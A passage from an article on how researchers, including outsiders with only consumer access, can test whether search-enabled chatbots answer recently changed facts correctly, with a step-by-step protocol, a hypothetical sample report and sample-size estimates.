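Researchers using a developer interface can turn search on and off, increase the model's reasoning with search off, paste documents into the prompt and add their own citation check. Together, these changes let them approximate all six conditions. However, they usually can't change the index behind the built-in search tool, and they aren't testing the consumer product itself.

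Traces help explain errors, as they did for Hirsch and colleagues, but traces alone don't measure the effect of retrieval. Even a complete trace doesn't show what the model would have answered without search, and a trimmed log may not show whether the right page reached the model.

Outside researchers can control everything only if they use open models and their own index, and their results may not carry over to larger commercial systems. The companies that make those systems could run all six conditions on their own products, but they would need to publish the questions and raw answers for anyone else to check the results.

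### A protocol for outsiders

Someone with access only to the consumer product can still run a useful test. It works best with short questions about facts that changed recently, because the model is unlikely to have learned the answers in training.

1. Write down the product, the type of account, the dates and the marking rules, and publish them with a date.
2. Collect 200 facts that changed in the past two months, such as who runs a company or which club a player belongs to, and 100 similar facts that did not change. Record a reliable source for each and check it again on the day of the test.
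3. Ask each question in a new conversation with memory turned off, using the same plain wording and no instruction to search. Save the answer, the links and a copy of every linked page.
4. Have two people independently mark each answer as right, outdated, wrong in another way, or declined. They should also record whether each link opens and whether the page contains the answer.
5. Ask 50 of the questions, chosen at random, again on the same day and once more a week later. The same-day repeats show the ordinary variation, and a much larger change after a week suggests an update.

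A fair report of a hypothetical test would read: "In the first week of March, the free version of Product X gave wrong answers to 20 of 200 questions about recently changed facts (10%, 95% confidence interval 7% to 15%) and declined to answer 10. For 25 of its 170 correct answers, the linked page did not contain the answer."

The report could add that the product probably got most of these answers from the web. Without search, Luna answered 23.3% of open questions about changed facts correctly, far below the 85% here. A harmless planted page could strengthen this conclusion. Questions about unchanged facts would show whether the product also makes mistakes when it could answer from memory.

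Because the test has no run without search, its result could not show that search made Product X more accurate, let alone that RAG reduces hallucination. It could support a comparison with another product only if the difference were large. With 200 questions per product, the test has about 80% power to distinguish an error rate of 10% from one of 20%. Distinguishing 10% from 13% at the same power would take about 1,770 questions per product.
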